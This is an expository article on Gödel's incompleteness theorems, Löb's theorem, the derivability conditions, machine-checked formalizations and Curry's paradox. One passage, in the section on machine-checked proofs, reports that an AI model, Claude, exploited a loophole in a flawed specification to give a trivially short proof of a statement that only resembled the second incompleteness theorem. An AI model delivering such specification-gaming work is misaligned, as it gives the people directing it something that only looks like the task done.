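# Löb's theorem, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and provability logic

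## How a theory of arithmetic can state facts about its own proofs

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem are results in mathematical logic about what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel's theorem, from 1931, states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that the theory proves a sentence of the form "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A. Provability logic, which grew out of both results, treats "it is provable that" as an operator, much as modal logic treats "it is necessary that", and describes the laws the operator obeys.

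A theory of arithmetic is only about numbers, so it needs some way to refer to proofs, which are strings of symbols. Gödel solved this by giving every string a code number. He first used the method to show that for some arithmetical sentences, such a theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation, a result known as the first incompleteness theorem.

### Theories and proofs

The language of arithmetic has the symbols 0, S (for "the next number"), +, ×, = and ≤, along with variables and the logical symbols ¬, ∧, ∨, →, ∀ ("for all numbers") and ∃ ("there is a number"). The term SSS0 is the numeral for 3. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is true or false of the natural numbers. A theory adds a set of axioms, which can be any set that a mechanical test can recognise. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by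 a rule of logic, such as the step from A and A→B to B. A machine can therefore also check whether a list is a proof.

The weakest theory in common use here is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) gives it seven axioms on top of the usual ones for equality. Different numbers have different successors, the numbers other than 0 are exactly the successors, and x ≤ y holds when some z gives z + x = y. The other four are rules of calculation: x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), x × 0 = 0 and x × Sy = (x × y) + x. These determine every particular sum and product, but Q proves very few general laws. For example, it proves m + n = n + m for each pair of particular numbers, but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

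Peano arithmetic (PA) fixes this with induction. For every formula φ(x), PA has an axiom that if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

Q is enough for the first incompleteness theorem, but the standard proofs of the second need a little induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A theory does not have to be explicitly about numbers. Set theory qualifies because one can define numbers in it and prove the translated axioms of Q. The theory of addition without multiplication is too weak to qualify. It is complete, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to it. From here on, T is a theory that contains Q.

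### Formulas and proofs as numbers

Any coding will do as long as one can pass mechanically from string to number and back. Freund's convenient coding uses the function π(a, b) = (a+b)(a+b+1)/2 + b, which gives every pair of numbers its own number. The empty list has code 0, and appending an entry a to a list with code c gives a list with code π(c, a) + 1. The term 0 corresponds to the list (0, 1), and the term St to the list (0, 2, code of t), where the first entry marks the string as a term and the second identifies its outermost symbol. Thus 0 has code 5, S0 has code 111 and SS0 has code 7372. The codes grow very quickly, but nobody needs to write them down. Formulas are coded in the same way, and since a proof is a list of formulas, it has a code too.

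Operations on strings now become functions on numbers. One function, for example, takes the code of A to the code of ¬A. Expressing such functions is difficult because the language has only + and × and no way of talking about lists. Gödel found a function β(b, c, i), definable from addition, multiplication and divisibility, such that for every finite list there are two numbers b and c for which β(b, c, i) is the entry at position i. A formula can use β to describe a whole computation. For instance, "y = 2^x" can be written as "there are b and c such that β(b, c, 0) = 1, each β(b, c, i+1) with i < x is twice β(b, c, i), and β(b, c, x) = y". The same method works for every primitive recursive function, which roughly means every function that a program can compute using loops whose length it fixes before entering them.

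Checking a proof takes only loops of that sort. The procedure decodes the number p into a list of formulas, tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and then tests whether the last line has code x. So there is an arithmetical formula Prf(p, x) that is true exactly when p codes a proof, from the axioms of T, of the formula with code x. For each number n, T proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) if n codes a proof of A, and ¬Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) if it does not, where ⌜A⌝ is the numeral for the code of A.

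The formula ∃p Prf(p, x) is the provability predicate of T, and □A is short for ∃p Prf(p, ⌜A⌝).

T ⊢ A means that a proof of A from T's axioms exists. It is a statement about T, made from outside T, whereas □A is a formula of arithmetic, a very long string of symbols like S, + and ∃, and can occur inside other formulas. □A is true of the natural numbers exactly when T ⊢ A. Whether T *proves* □A is a separate question, and the answer depends on T.

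### Why T proves every true Σ1 sentence

A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over numbers up to some limit, as in "for all x ≤ 100". A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is an x such that θ(x)", where every quantifier in θ is bounded. Checking θ(x) for a particular x takes finitely many steps, so a computer that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm the sentence if it is true and run forever if it is false. For example, "Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" is Σ1. The negation of a Σ1 sentence is called a Π1 sentence, so Goldbach's conjecture, which negates this example, is Π1. □A is also Σ1, up to some routine rewriting, and its search runs through all possible proofs.

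T proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness, because one can write out the finite check of such a sentence as a formal proof. Freund proves this by induction on the structure of the sentence. Particular calculations follow from the axioms of Q. For example, SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) = SSS0 is a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. Q also proves that different numerals stand for different numbers. The steps for "and" and "or" are straightforward. For a bounded "for all x ≤ n", Q proves that x ≤ n implies x = 0 or x = 1 or … or x = n, so the proof can take the cases one at a time. For "there is an x", one takes a number that makes the sentence true, proves that instance, and concludes that such an x exists. T itself needs no induction axioms for these proofs.

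Now apply the result to □A. If T ⊢ A, then □A is a true Σ1 sentence, and therefore T ⊢ □A. This is the first of three "derivability conditions", D1. (Getting T to prove the corresponding implication □A→□□A takes a good deal more work.)

### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true, and sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness. Σ1-soundness implies consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false Σ1 sentence 0 = 1. This equation counts as Σ1 because adding an unused existential quantifier doesn't change its meaning.

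If T is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. Suppose a consistent T proved Goldbach's conjecture, which is a Π1 sentence. If the conjecture were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove the negation too and be inconsistent. The same argument works for any Π1 sentence. Freund shows that for theories containing Q, the converse also holds, so consistency is equivalent to the truth of every provable Π1 sentence.

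A consistent theory could, however, prove a false Σ1 sentence, "there is an x such that θ(x)" when there is no such x. It would also prove ¬θ(0), ¬θ(1), ¬θ(2) and so on, but a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these theorems, so they need not lead to a contradiction. In his original paper, Gödel assumed that this situation doesn't arise for any formula θ, and he called the assumption ω-consistency. Σ1-soundness is the part of that assumption that his proof needs.

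### The diagonal lemma

Gödel's argument requires a sentence equivalent to a claim about its own code. The diagonal lemma provides one for any claim that arithmetic can express. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that T ⊢ B ↔ F(⌜B⌝).

In the usual codings, B cannot contain the numeral for its own code, because a sentence's code is always larger than any number whose numeral appears in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. But B can contain a *description* of its code. English has an analogue. If we fill the blank in the phrase "filling the blank in ___ with that phrase's own quotation gives something unprovable" with the phrase's own quotation, we get a sentence that describes a certain string. Following that description produces the sentence itself.

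Let diag(u) be the code of the formula obtained by replacing the free variable in the formula with code u by the numeral for u. This operation is mechanical, so there is a formula Diag(u, v) expressing "diag(u) = v", and for each particular u, T proves that diag(u) is the only v that satisfies it. This makes the proof of the lemma short.

1. Let A(u) be the formula ∃v (Diag(u, v) ∧ F(v)), that is, "diag(u) has the property F".
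2. Let a be the code of A(u), and let B be the sentence A(a), with the numeral for a in place of u.
3. By the definition of diag, diag(a) is the code of B. T proves that ⌜B⌝ is the one and only v for which Diag(a, v) holds.
4. B is the sentence ∃v (Diag(a, v) ∧ F(v)), so T proves that B is equivalent to F(⌜B⌝).

The proof is not circular. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), which gives it in this form, points out that A is complete before anyone substitutes its code, and that no step presupposes B. T proves only that B and F(⌜B⌝) have the same truth value, and they are different sentences with different codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking too seriously the common gloss that the lemma produces a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property F.

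### The first incompleteness theorem

Let F(x) be the formula ¬∃p Prf(p, x), which means "x is not provable". The lemma gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, such that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

*If T is consistent, T does not prove G.* Suppose T ⊢ G. Then T ⊢ □G by D1. But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so T ⊢ ¬G, and T is inconsistent.

*If T is Σ1-sound, T does not prove ¬G.* Suppose T ⊢ ¬G. By the same equivalence, T ⊢ □G. Since □G is a Σ1 sentence, it is true by Σ1-soundness, so T proves G. But then T proves both G and ¬G, which is impossible because a Σ1-sound theory is consistent.

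A Σ1-sound theory therefore leaves G undecided. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves the theorem in Lean, a program that checks every inference, for theories even weaker than Q. Its main proof does not use G. A machine can list the formulas φ(x) for which T ⊢ ¬φ(⌜φ⌝), so if T is Σ1-sound, there is a formula ρ(x) that T proves for exactly the codes of those formulas. When φ is ρ itself, this means that T proves ρ(⌜ρ⌝) if and only if T proves ¬ρ(⌜ρ⌝). Since T is consistent, it proves neither.

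J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough for incompleteness, but he had to use a different sentence in place of G.

If T is consistent, G is true. T does not prove G, so ¬□G is true, and the equivalence between G and ¬□G follows from the true axioms of Q. Other theories can still prove G. For example, adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line. But this new theory has its own Gödel sentence, which it does not prove if it is consistent.

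The theorem also shows that D1 must remain a rule about theorems. If T proved A→□A for every sentence A, it would prove G→□G. Since T also proves G→¬□G, it would then prove ¬G, which no Σ1-sound theory proves.

Let U be the theory obtained by adding ¬G to a consistent T instead. U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would give a proof of G in T, and T has none. Yet U proves the sentence "there is a proof of G in T", which is Σ1 and false, so U is not Σ1-sound. Every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold, and a model of U must contain an element that satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of G". That element cannot be any of 0, 1, 2, …, because U proves of each of them that it is not such a code. The model must therefore be nonstandard, meaning that it has further elements after all the ordinary numbers, and one of these satisfies the formula.

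U also shows that the second half of the theorem needs its hypothesis. Assume that T has enough arithmetic for routine reasoning about proofs. Then U proves that G has a proof in T, and hence in U. It also proves that ¬G has a proof in U, because ¬G is an axiom of U. U therefore proves that every sentence has a proof in U, including U's own Gödel sentence. So U refutes that sentence, even though U is consistent.

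## The derivability conditions and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Half of the first incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. The argument is short and uses only elementary facts about proofs, so one might expect T to prove the arithmetical form of this implication, Con(T) → ¬□G. Here Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which means that T does not prove ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. T also proves that ¬□G is equivalent to G. So if T proved both the implication and Con(T), it would prove G, which no consistent T does. Hence a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

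We still have to prove that T can carry out the argument. Three properties of the provability predicate, which hold for all sentences A and B, are enough for the proof.

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A→B) → (□A→□B).
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Σ1-completeness has already given us D1.

D2 reflects the rule for inferring B from A and A→B. Given a proof of A→B and a proof of A, one can write one list after the other and add B as the last line to get a proof of B. T must prove that this works for any two proofs, so it must prove that any two coded lists can be joined and that the result satisfies Prf. Proving these facts requires induction. Induction for Σ1 formulas is enough, and the theory that adds it to the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order is called IΣ1. From here on, T contains IΣ1 unless the text describes it as weaker.

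### Why D3 holds

D3 does not follow from D1, although the two look similar. D1 starts with an actual proof of A, which has a particular code, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. For D3, the proof in T must work for an unspecified p, assuming only that Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) holds. In a nonstandard model, p might be larger than every ordinary number, and no calculation that we could write down would reach it.

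The usual way to prove D3 is to formalize the proof of Σ1-completeness inside T. This gives T ⊢ σ→□σ for every Σ1 sentence σ, and D3 is the case where σ is □A. The restriction to Σ1 sentences is necessary because, as we saw, a Σ1-sound T does not prove G→□G. The proof is by induction on the structure of σ. Subformulas of σ can contain free variables, so the claim has to cover formulas as well as sentences. Let □σ(ẋ) mean that T proves the sentence we get from σ(x) by replacing the variable with the numeral for x. The general claim is then T ⊢ σ(x) → □σ(ẋ), and similarly for several variables.

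For example, T must prove that if x + y = z, then □(ẋ + ẏ = ż), and it does so by induction on y.

1. If y is 0, then z is x. The sentence with numerals is an instance of the axiom x + 0 = x, so it has a proof.
2. Suppose there is a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ż. The numeral for y + 1 is S followed by the numeral for y. Adding a few lines that use the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) gives a proof of ẋ + Sẏ = Sż, which is the required sentence for y + 1.

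T needs induction to prove this for all x and y at once, whereas working outside T, we can write out the calculation for each particular x and y without an induction axiom. The induction formula expresses the existence of a proof, so it is Σ1, and IΣ1 therefore suffices.

The other steps build on these cases. For "and", T proves A→(B→(A∧B)), so by D1 T also proves that this sentence is provable, and applying D2 twice gives □A→(□B→□(A∧B)). For "there is an x", a proof for one numeral yields a proof of the existential statement. The bounded quantifier "for all x ≤ y" needs another induction on y, which combines a proof covering the numbers up to y with a proof for y + 1. Applying the result to the formula Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) gives D3.

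Textbooks often pass over the step from x to its numeral. For example, Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, reports that the lecture notes he followed never mention that a numeral contains no variables, so substitution doesn't change it. The proof needs this fact. It is obvious for any particular numeral, but the theory must prove it for the numeral of an arbitrary x, again by induction.

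How much induction these arguments need depends partly on the coding. Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that for the standard codings, all three conditions hold in elementary arithmetic, which has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers, plus an axiom that powers always exist. D3 may fail in Q.

### The proof

Let G be the Gödel sentence, so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The proof uses ¬□G in the equivalent form □G → ⊥.

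1. T ⊢ G → (□G→⊥), by the choice of G.
2. T ⊢ □(G → (□G→⊥)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □(□G→⊥), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → (□□G→□⊥), by applying D2 again to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, by contraposition.
8. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, by the choice of G.

Suppose T ⊢ Con(T). Then T ⊢ G by line 8, and T is inconsistent by the first incompleteness theorem. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

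Line 7 is the implication from the beginning of this section, now proved in T. Line 6 means that if G had a proof, T would prove both that G is provable and that it is not, and so would prove a contradiction.

The converse of line 8 is easier and does not use D3. Since a contradiction implies everything, T ⊢ ⊥→G. D1 and D2 turn this into T ⊢ □⊥→□G, and contraposition gives T ⊢ ¬□G→¬□⊥, which is equivalent to G→Con(T). Therefore

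T ⊢ G ↔ Con(T).

The Gödel sentence G was constructed by diagonalization to be unprovable, but T proves that it is equivalent to Con(T), a plain statement that logicians had wanted to prove for independent reasons. The same holds for every Gödel sentence for the standard provability predicate of T, so all of them are equivalent in T, however they are constructed. If T is Σ1-sound, the first incompleteness theorem shows that T does not prove ¬G, and therefore T does not prove ¬Con(T).

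If T is consistent, it does not prove the general statement that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. For each particular n, however, T does prove that n is not such a code, because checking this takes only a finite calculation. Grobner points out that the provability of all these instances is no evidence of consistency, since an inconsistent T proves them too.

### The theorem inside T

The second incompleteness theorem is so far a statement about T, made from outside. T can also prove it, in the form

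T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□Con(T).

Applying D1 and D2 to line 8, T ⊢ Con(T)→G, gives T ⊢ □Con(T)→□G. Line 6 gives T ⊢ □G→□⊥, so T ⊢ □Con(T)→□⊥. The contrapositive is the formalized theorem.

The unformalized theorem states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). The formalized version adds that T itself proves this implication. The axioms of T are therefore enough to show that a proof of Con(T) would lead to a contradiction, and we need not assume that they are true. If T is consistent, however, it cannot prove without the consistency hypothesis that Con(T) is unprovable. T proves □⊥→□Con(T), because anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of ¬□Con(T) would immediately give a proof of Con(T).

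Together, the two directions give T ⊢ Con(T) ↔ ¬□Con(T). This is the equivalence that defined G, with Con(T) in place of G. Con(T) is therefore itself a Gödel sentence, although writing it down doesn't require the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the same equivalence in modal logic, without mentioning numbers or codes.

### From Gödel's sketch to machine-checked proofs

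Gödel only sketched the second theorem, in the short final section of his 1931 paper. He called the paper "Part I" and announced a sequel with a detailed proof, but never published the sequel. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof in 1939, using a complicated list of conditions on the provability predicate. Löb simplified their list to D1, D2 and D3 in the paper that contains his own theorem. With these conditions, one need not reproduce the whole proof of the first theorem inside T. Most of the remaining work is verifying D2 and D3, and many presentations leave large parts of it to the reader.

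Proof assistants such as Lean do not allow such gaps. Natarajan Shankar used one to check the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, but the second took much longer. In *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, O'Connor (2005) proved Rosser's version of the first theorem in the proof assistant Coq. He explained that the second did not follow because his proof was in Coq's own logic, whereas the second theorem needs a proof inside arithmetic. He listed D1–D3 as the remaining work and called D3 the hardest. Saitou and Noguchi write that his development assumes as axioms several facts needed for the second theorem, but O'Connor claims only the first theorem in the 2005 paper.

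Lawrence Paulson completed the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. He started after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved it rigorously. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), Paulson replaces arithmetic with a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are also hereditarily finite. The theory is as strong as PA, and since it can express pairs and lists directly, he did not need Gödel's β function or any number theory.

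The change made one part of D3 harder. Every number has exactly one numeral, but the set {0, 1} can be written in two ways, depending on which element one inserts first. Because a set need not have a unique term, Paulson used a relation between sets and the terms that denote them. He then had to prove that if x ∈ y, the theory proves the corresponding sentence for any terms denoting x and y. His induction treated x ∈ y and x ⊆ y together and took nearly 340 lines. The second theorem took about 4,600 of the development's roughly 12,400 lines, and the last four months of about a year's part-time work.

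In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel look for general conditions under which the theorems hold. They leave the logic partly unspecified and state what it must satisfy as hypotheses, which lets them compare different proofs from the literature. To test the approach, they improve Paulson's result. His proof assumes that the theory is true of the hereditarily finite sets, while theirs drops that assumption and does not use models.

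Saitou and Noguchi returned to arithmetic with their Lean 4 development, which they described in September 2026. They first derive the second theorem from D1–D3 and the diagonal lemma, then construct a provability predicate that meets the conditions. Their final theorem covers every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains IΣ1 and has a Δ1-definable set of axioms, meaning that both a Σ1 formula and a Π1 formula define the set. IΣ1 and PA are examples. If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), and if T is Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬Con(T).

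Saitou and Noguchi argued through models because direct formal derivations would have been unmanageable. Lean is a formal system, and IΣ1 is a second one defined inside it. Proving D2 and D3 directly would require building derivations in IΣ1 about a third, the coded version of T. They instead use the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models. They take an arbitrary model of IΣ1, which may be nonstandard, and reason about its elements in ordinary mathematics. Any sentence they show to hold in an arbitrary model must have a derivation in IΣ1, so they don't have to write one out.

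The authors must still check that each notion used in an induction is simple enough, because IΣ1 has induction only for Σ1 formulas. Lean can often do this automatically. They also need an explicit formula for Con(T), because the theorem is about a particular sentence. The method's drawback is that it does not construct the derivations. The authors acknowledge that doing so would be worthwhile, partly because the direct constructions also work in much weaker theories.

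Saitou and Noguchi knew of no earlier full mechanization within arithmetic. Coquand had reported one in June 2026 for Church's basic recursive arithmetic, a theory without quantifiers whose formulas combine equations between primitive recursive functions. The Lean proof of the second theorem itself dates from September 2024. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all of Coquand's roughly 50,000 lines in the proof assistant Agda, under Coquand's direction.

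An earlier version of that project proved the wrong theorem. Its specification required the function that decodes proofs to recognise every genuine proof, but not to reject everything else. A function that wrongly decodes some number as a proof of 0 = 1 meets this specification. The corresponding "consistency" sentence is then false, and the theory can refute it by calculation, so a consistent theory trivially does not prove it. Claude used this loophole to give a very short proof of a statement that looked like the second incompleteness theorem. Agda accepted the proof because it was valid, and Coquand noticed that the statement did not have its intended meaning.

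### Two misreadings

The second theorem is not a reason to doubt that theories like PA are consistent, though some people take it as one. It applies to every consistent theory of the right kind, including those whose axioms are all true. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency, and by the second theorem no consistent theory of this kind proves that sentence. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore show that PA is inconsistent. Even without Gödel's result, a proof of Con(T) in T would do little to reassure someone who doubted T, because the proof would rest on the axioms in doubt.

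The theorem concerns proofs in T of T's own consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and other theories can prove Con(T). Set theory, for example, easily proves that PA is consistent. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic preserve truth, so PA does not prove 0 = 1, which is false. O'Connor checked a proof of this kind in Coq, and Saitou and Noguchi proved the consistency of PA in Lean to apply their theorem to PA.

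Such proofs will not persuade a reader who is more suspicious of set theory than of PA. Hilbert had hoped to justify strong theories by proving their consistency with much weaker means, and the theorem is an obstacle to this. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so neither does any theory contained in PA. Nor can PA prove that set theory is consistent, because such a proof would also yield Con(PA). However, a theory can prove Con(PA) without being strictly stronger than PA, contrary to Paulson's claim that only a strictly stronger system can prove a theory's consistency. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using very elementary arithmetic together with induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. If this induction is restricted to formulas without quantifiers, the resulting theory still proves Con(PA) but does not prove everything that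 PA proves.

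## Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

The Gödel sentence comes from applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable". Applying the lemma to "x is provable" gives a sentence H such that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Informally, H is the sentence "this sentence is provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether such a sentence is provable or independent, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it.

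Assuming that T proves G leads to a contradiction, so T does not prove G. The same approach does not settle whether T proves H, because it yields no contradiction in either case. If T proves H, then □H is true, and so is H. If T does not prove H, then □H is false, and so is H. A search through all proofs would eventually confirm H if it were true, but only by finding a proof of H, and the definition of H does not show whether one exists.

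Henkin did not ask whether T might refute H, and Halbach and Visser suggest in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that he had probably ruled this out. If T proved ¬H, it would prove ¬□H, the statement that T does not prove H. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem forbids if T is consistent.

Some sentences that are equivalent to their own provability are obviously provable. For example, T proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), so it proves that they are equivalent. Henkin was asking about sentences built to express their own provability. These vary with the coding, the provability formula and the method of construction, so it seemed possible that some were provable and others were not. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the provability formula, but Henkin objected that Kreisel's formulas were not the standard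 one. The question was still open for the standard formula.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered it with a more general theorem:

*If T ⊢ □A→A, then T ⊢ A.*

Half of the equivalence that defines H is T ⊢ □H→H, so the theorem gives T ⊢ H. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable and true. The coding and the construction of H make no difference as long as the provability predicate satisfies D1–D3. Such uniformity is unusual. For example, arithmetic can also define truth for Σ1 sentences, so one can ask about a sentence that states its own Σ1-truth. Halbach and Visser report that the answer then depends on the coding and the construction of the sentence.

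Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. In his paper, Löb credits the general form to the journal's anonymous referee, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

The general form of Löb's theorem implies that T proves □A→A, an instance of *reflection*, only when T proves A. The implication is then trivial, because a theorem follows from any assumption. This is surprising because if T is sound, whatever it proves is true, so every instance of reflection is true. One might therefore expect T to prove at least some instances for sentences A that it can neither prove nor refute.

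For the proof, suppose that T ⊢ □A→A. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then A", gives a sentence B such that T ⊢ B ↔ (□B→A).

1. T ⊢ B → (□B→A), by the choice of B.
2. T ⊢ □(B → (□B→A)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □B → □(□B→A), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □B → (□□B→□A), by applying D2 again to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. T ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □B → A, from line 6 and the hypothesis T ⊢ □A→A.
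8. T ⊢ B, by the choice of B.
9. T ⊢ □B, by D1.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines are the same as in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, with B in place of G and A in place of ⊥. They do not use the hypothesis, so line 6 holds for every sentence A.

Löb's own presentation makes line 6 easier to understand. He first argues from outside T that if T proves B, it also proves A, because T then proves □B by D1, and B is equivalent to □B→A. He then carries out this argument inside T to get □B→□A. This step needs D3 because the argument uses D1, and T has to prove the corresponding implication □B→□□B.

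### An unsolved conjecture

Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, and let T be PA. Nobody knows whether A is true or whether PA proves it. Still, "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" is correct, because PA is sound.

If a number theorist proved this implication in PA, the ten lines above would turn that proof into a proof of Goldbach's conjecture itself. Those lines use no number theory beyond the routine facts behind D1–D3, so the proof of the implication must already contain all the difficulty of the conjecture.

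The negation ¬A is a Σ1 sentence, so if it is true, PA proves it and hence also □¬A→¬A. If ¬A is false, PA does not prove it, and by Löb's theorem it does not prove □¬A→¬A either. PA therefore proves at most one of □A→A and □¬A→¬A, although both are true.

*Proof of Löb's theorem*, on the online mathematics reference Arbital, traces the failure to nonstandard proofs. If T does not prove A, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □A→A either, so T has a model in which □A holds and A is false. The element that satisfies "p codes a proof of A" must be nonstandard, as in the models of T + ¬G. It does not code a real proof, so A need not hold in the model.

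### The theorem inside T

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

T ⊢ □(□A→A) → □A.

One way to show this is to formalize the ten-line proof. Halbach and Visser give a shorter derivation, which applies Löb's theorem to the sentence we want to prove, L. It is enough to show that T ⊢ □L→L, so we reason in T from the assumptions □L and □(□A→A).

1. □□(□A→A) follows from the second assumption by D3.
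2. □□A follows from □L and line 1 by D2, because L is the implication from □(□A→A) to □A.
3. □A follows from □(□A→A) and line 2 by D2.

Thus T proves that □L and □(□A→A) together imply □A, which is the same as □L→L. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ L.

The original theorem follows from the formalized version. If T ⊢ □A→A, then T ⊢ □(□A→A) by D1, so T ⊢ □A by the formalized version, and T ⊢ A by the hypothesis. The formalized version is also the characteristic axiom of the modal logic GL.

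### Each theorem yields the other

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T), so Löb's theorem becomes "if T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ ⊥". A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T). The same substitution in the formalized version of Löb's theorem gives □Con(T)→□⊥, the contrapositive of the formalized second incompleteness theorem.

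Deriving Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires a second theory. Suppose that T ⊢ □A→A, and let U be T plus the axiom ¬A.

1. U proves ¬□A, because it proves both □A→A and ¬A.
2. U is inconsistent exactly when T proves A. This follows from the deduction theorem, a basic fact of logic: if T together with an axiom X proves Y, then T alone proves X→Y. So a contradiction in U gives T ⊢ ¬A→⊥, and hence T ⊢ A. Conversely, if T proves A, then U proves both A and ¬A.
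3. T can prove the equivalence in step 2, since it only involves rearranging proofs. So T, and therefore U, proves that ¬□A is equivalent to Con(U).
4. By steps 1 and 3, U ⊢ Con(U).
5. By the second incompleteness theorem for U, U is inconsistent. By step 2, T ⊢ A.

This derivation does not use the sentence B. It uses the diagonal lemma only through Gödel's theorem, which is applied to U rather than T. The two results are thus equivalent as general statements about all theories of this kind. For Goldbach's conjecture, U is PA plus the axiom that a counterexample exists. If PA proved the reflection instance, U would prove its own consistency, so U would be inconsistent and PA would prove the conjecture.

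### Curry's paradox

At the referee's suggestion, Löb ended his paper with an argument in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let C be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, so is A, because that is what C states. Since we supposed that C is true, A is true. This shows that if C is true, then A is true, which is what C states. So C is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true.

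This is a version of Curry's paradox, named after Haskell Curry, who published a related paradox about properties in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Löb and Peter Geach, both in 1955, were the first to derive it from principles about truth alone. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it does not use negation, so changing the logic of "not" does not necessarily block it. Gödel had turned a paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, and Löb's paper went in the opposite direction, from theorem to paradox. Johan van Benthem called this a "strange anti-parallel" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox*).

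The paradox depends on the truth schema, the principle that Tr(A)↔A holds for every sentence A, where Tr(A) means "A is true".

| | Truth | Provability in T |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | C ↔ (Tr(C)→A) | B ↔ (□B→A) |
| What follows from the predicate | Tr(C) gives C, and these two give A | □B gives □(□B→A) and □□B, and these two give □A |
| Removing □ from □A | not needed | needs □A→A |
| The rest | Tr(C)→A, so C, so Tr(C), so A | □B→A, so B, so □B, so A |

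The last row is the same in both columns. It includes the steps from C to Tr(C) and from B to □B, the second of which follows from D1. The arguments differ in how they get from "true" or "provable" back to the sentence itself. For truth, this step is allowed for every sentence, even a false one, so the argument proves everything. In Löb's proof, the step appears only once, as the hypothesis T ⊢ □A→A about a particular sentence A. If the hypothesis holds, A is a theorem. Otherwise, the proof stops at □B→□A.

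Suppose an arithmetical formula Tr satisfied the truth schema in T. Then D1, D2 and D3 would hold for Tr, since each follows immediately from the schema. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem would also hold for every sentence A, so T would prove every sentence. A consistent T therefore has no such formula, which is one form of Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable. The usual response to Curry's paradox is likewise to restrict the truth schema. In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, for example, each truth predicate applies only to sentences of the languages below it.

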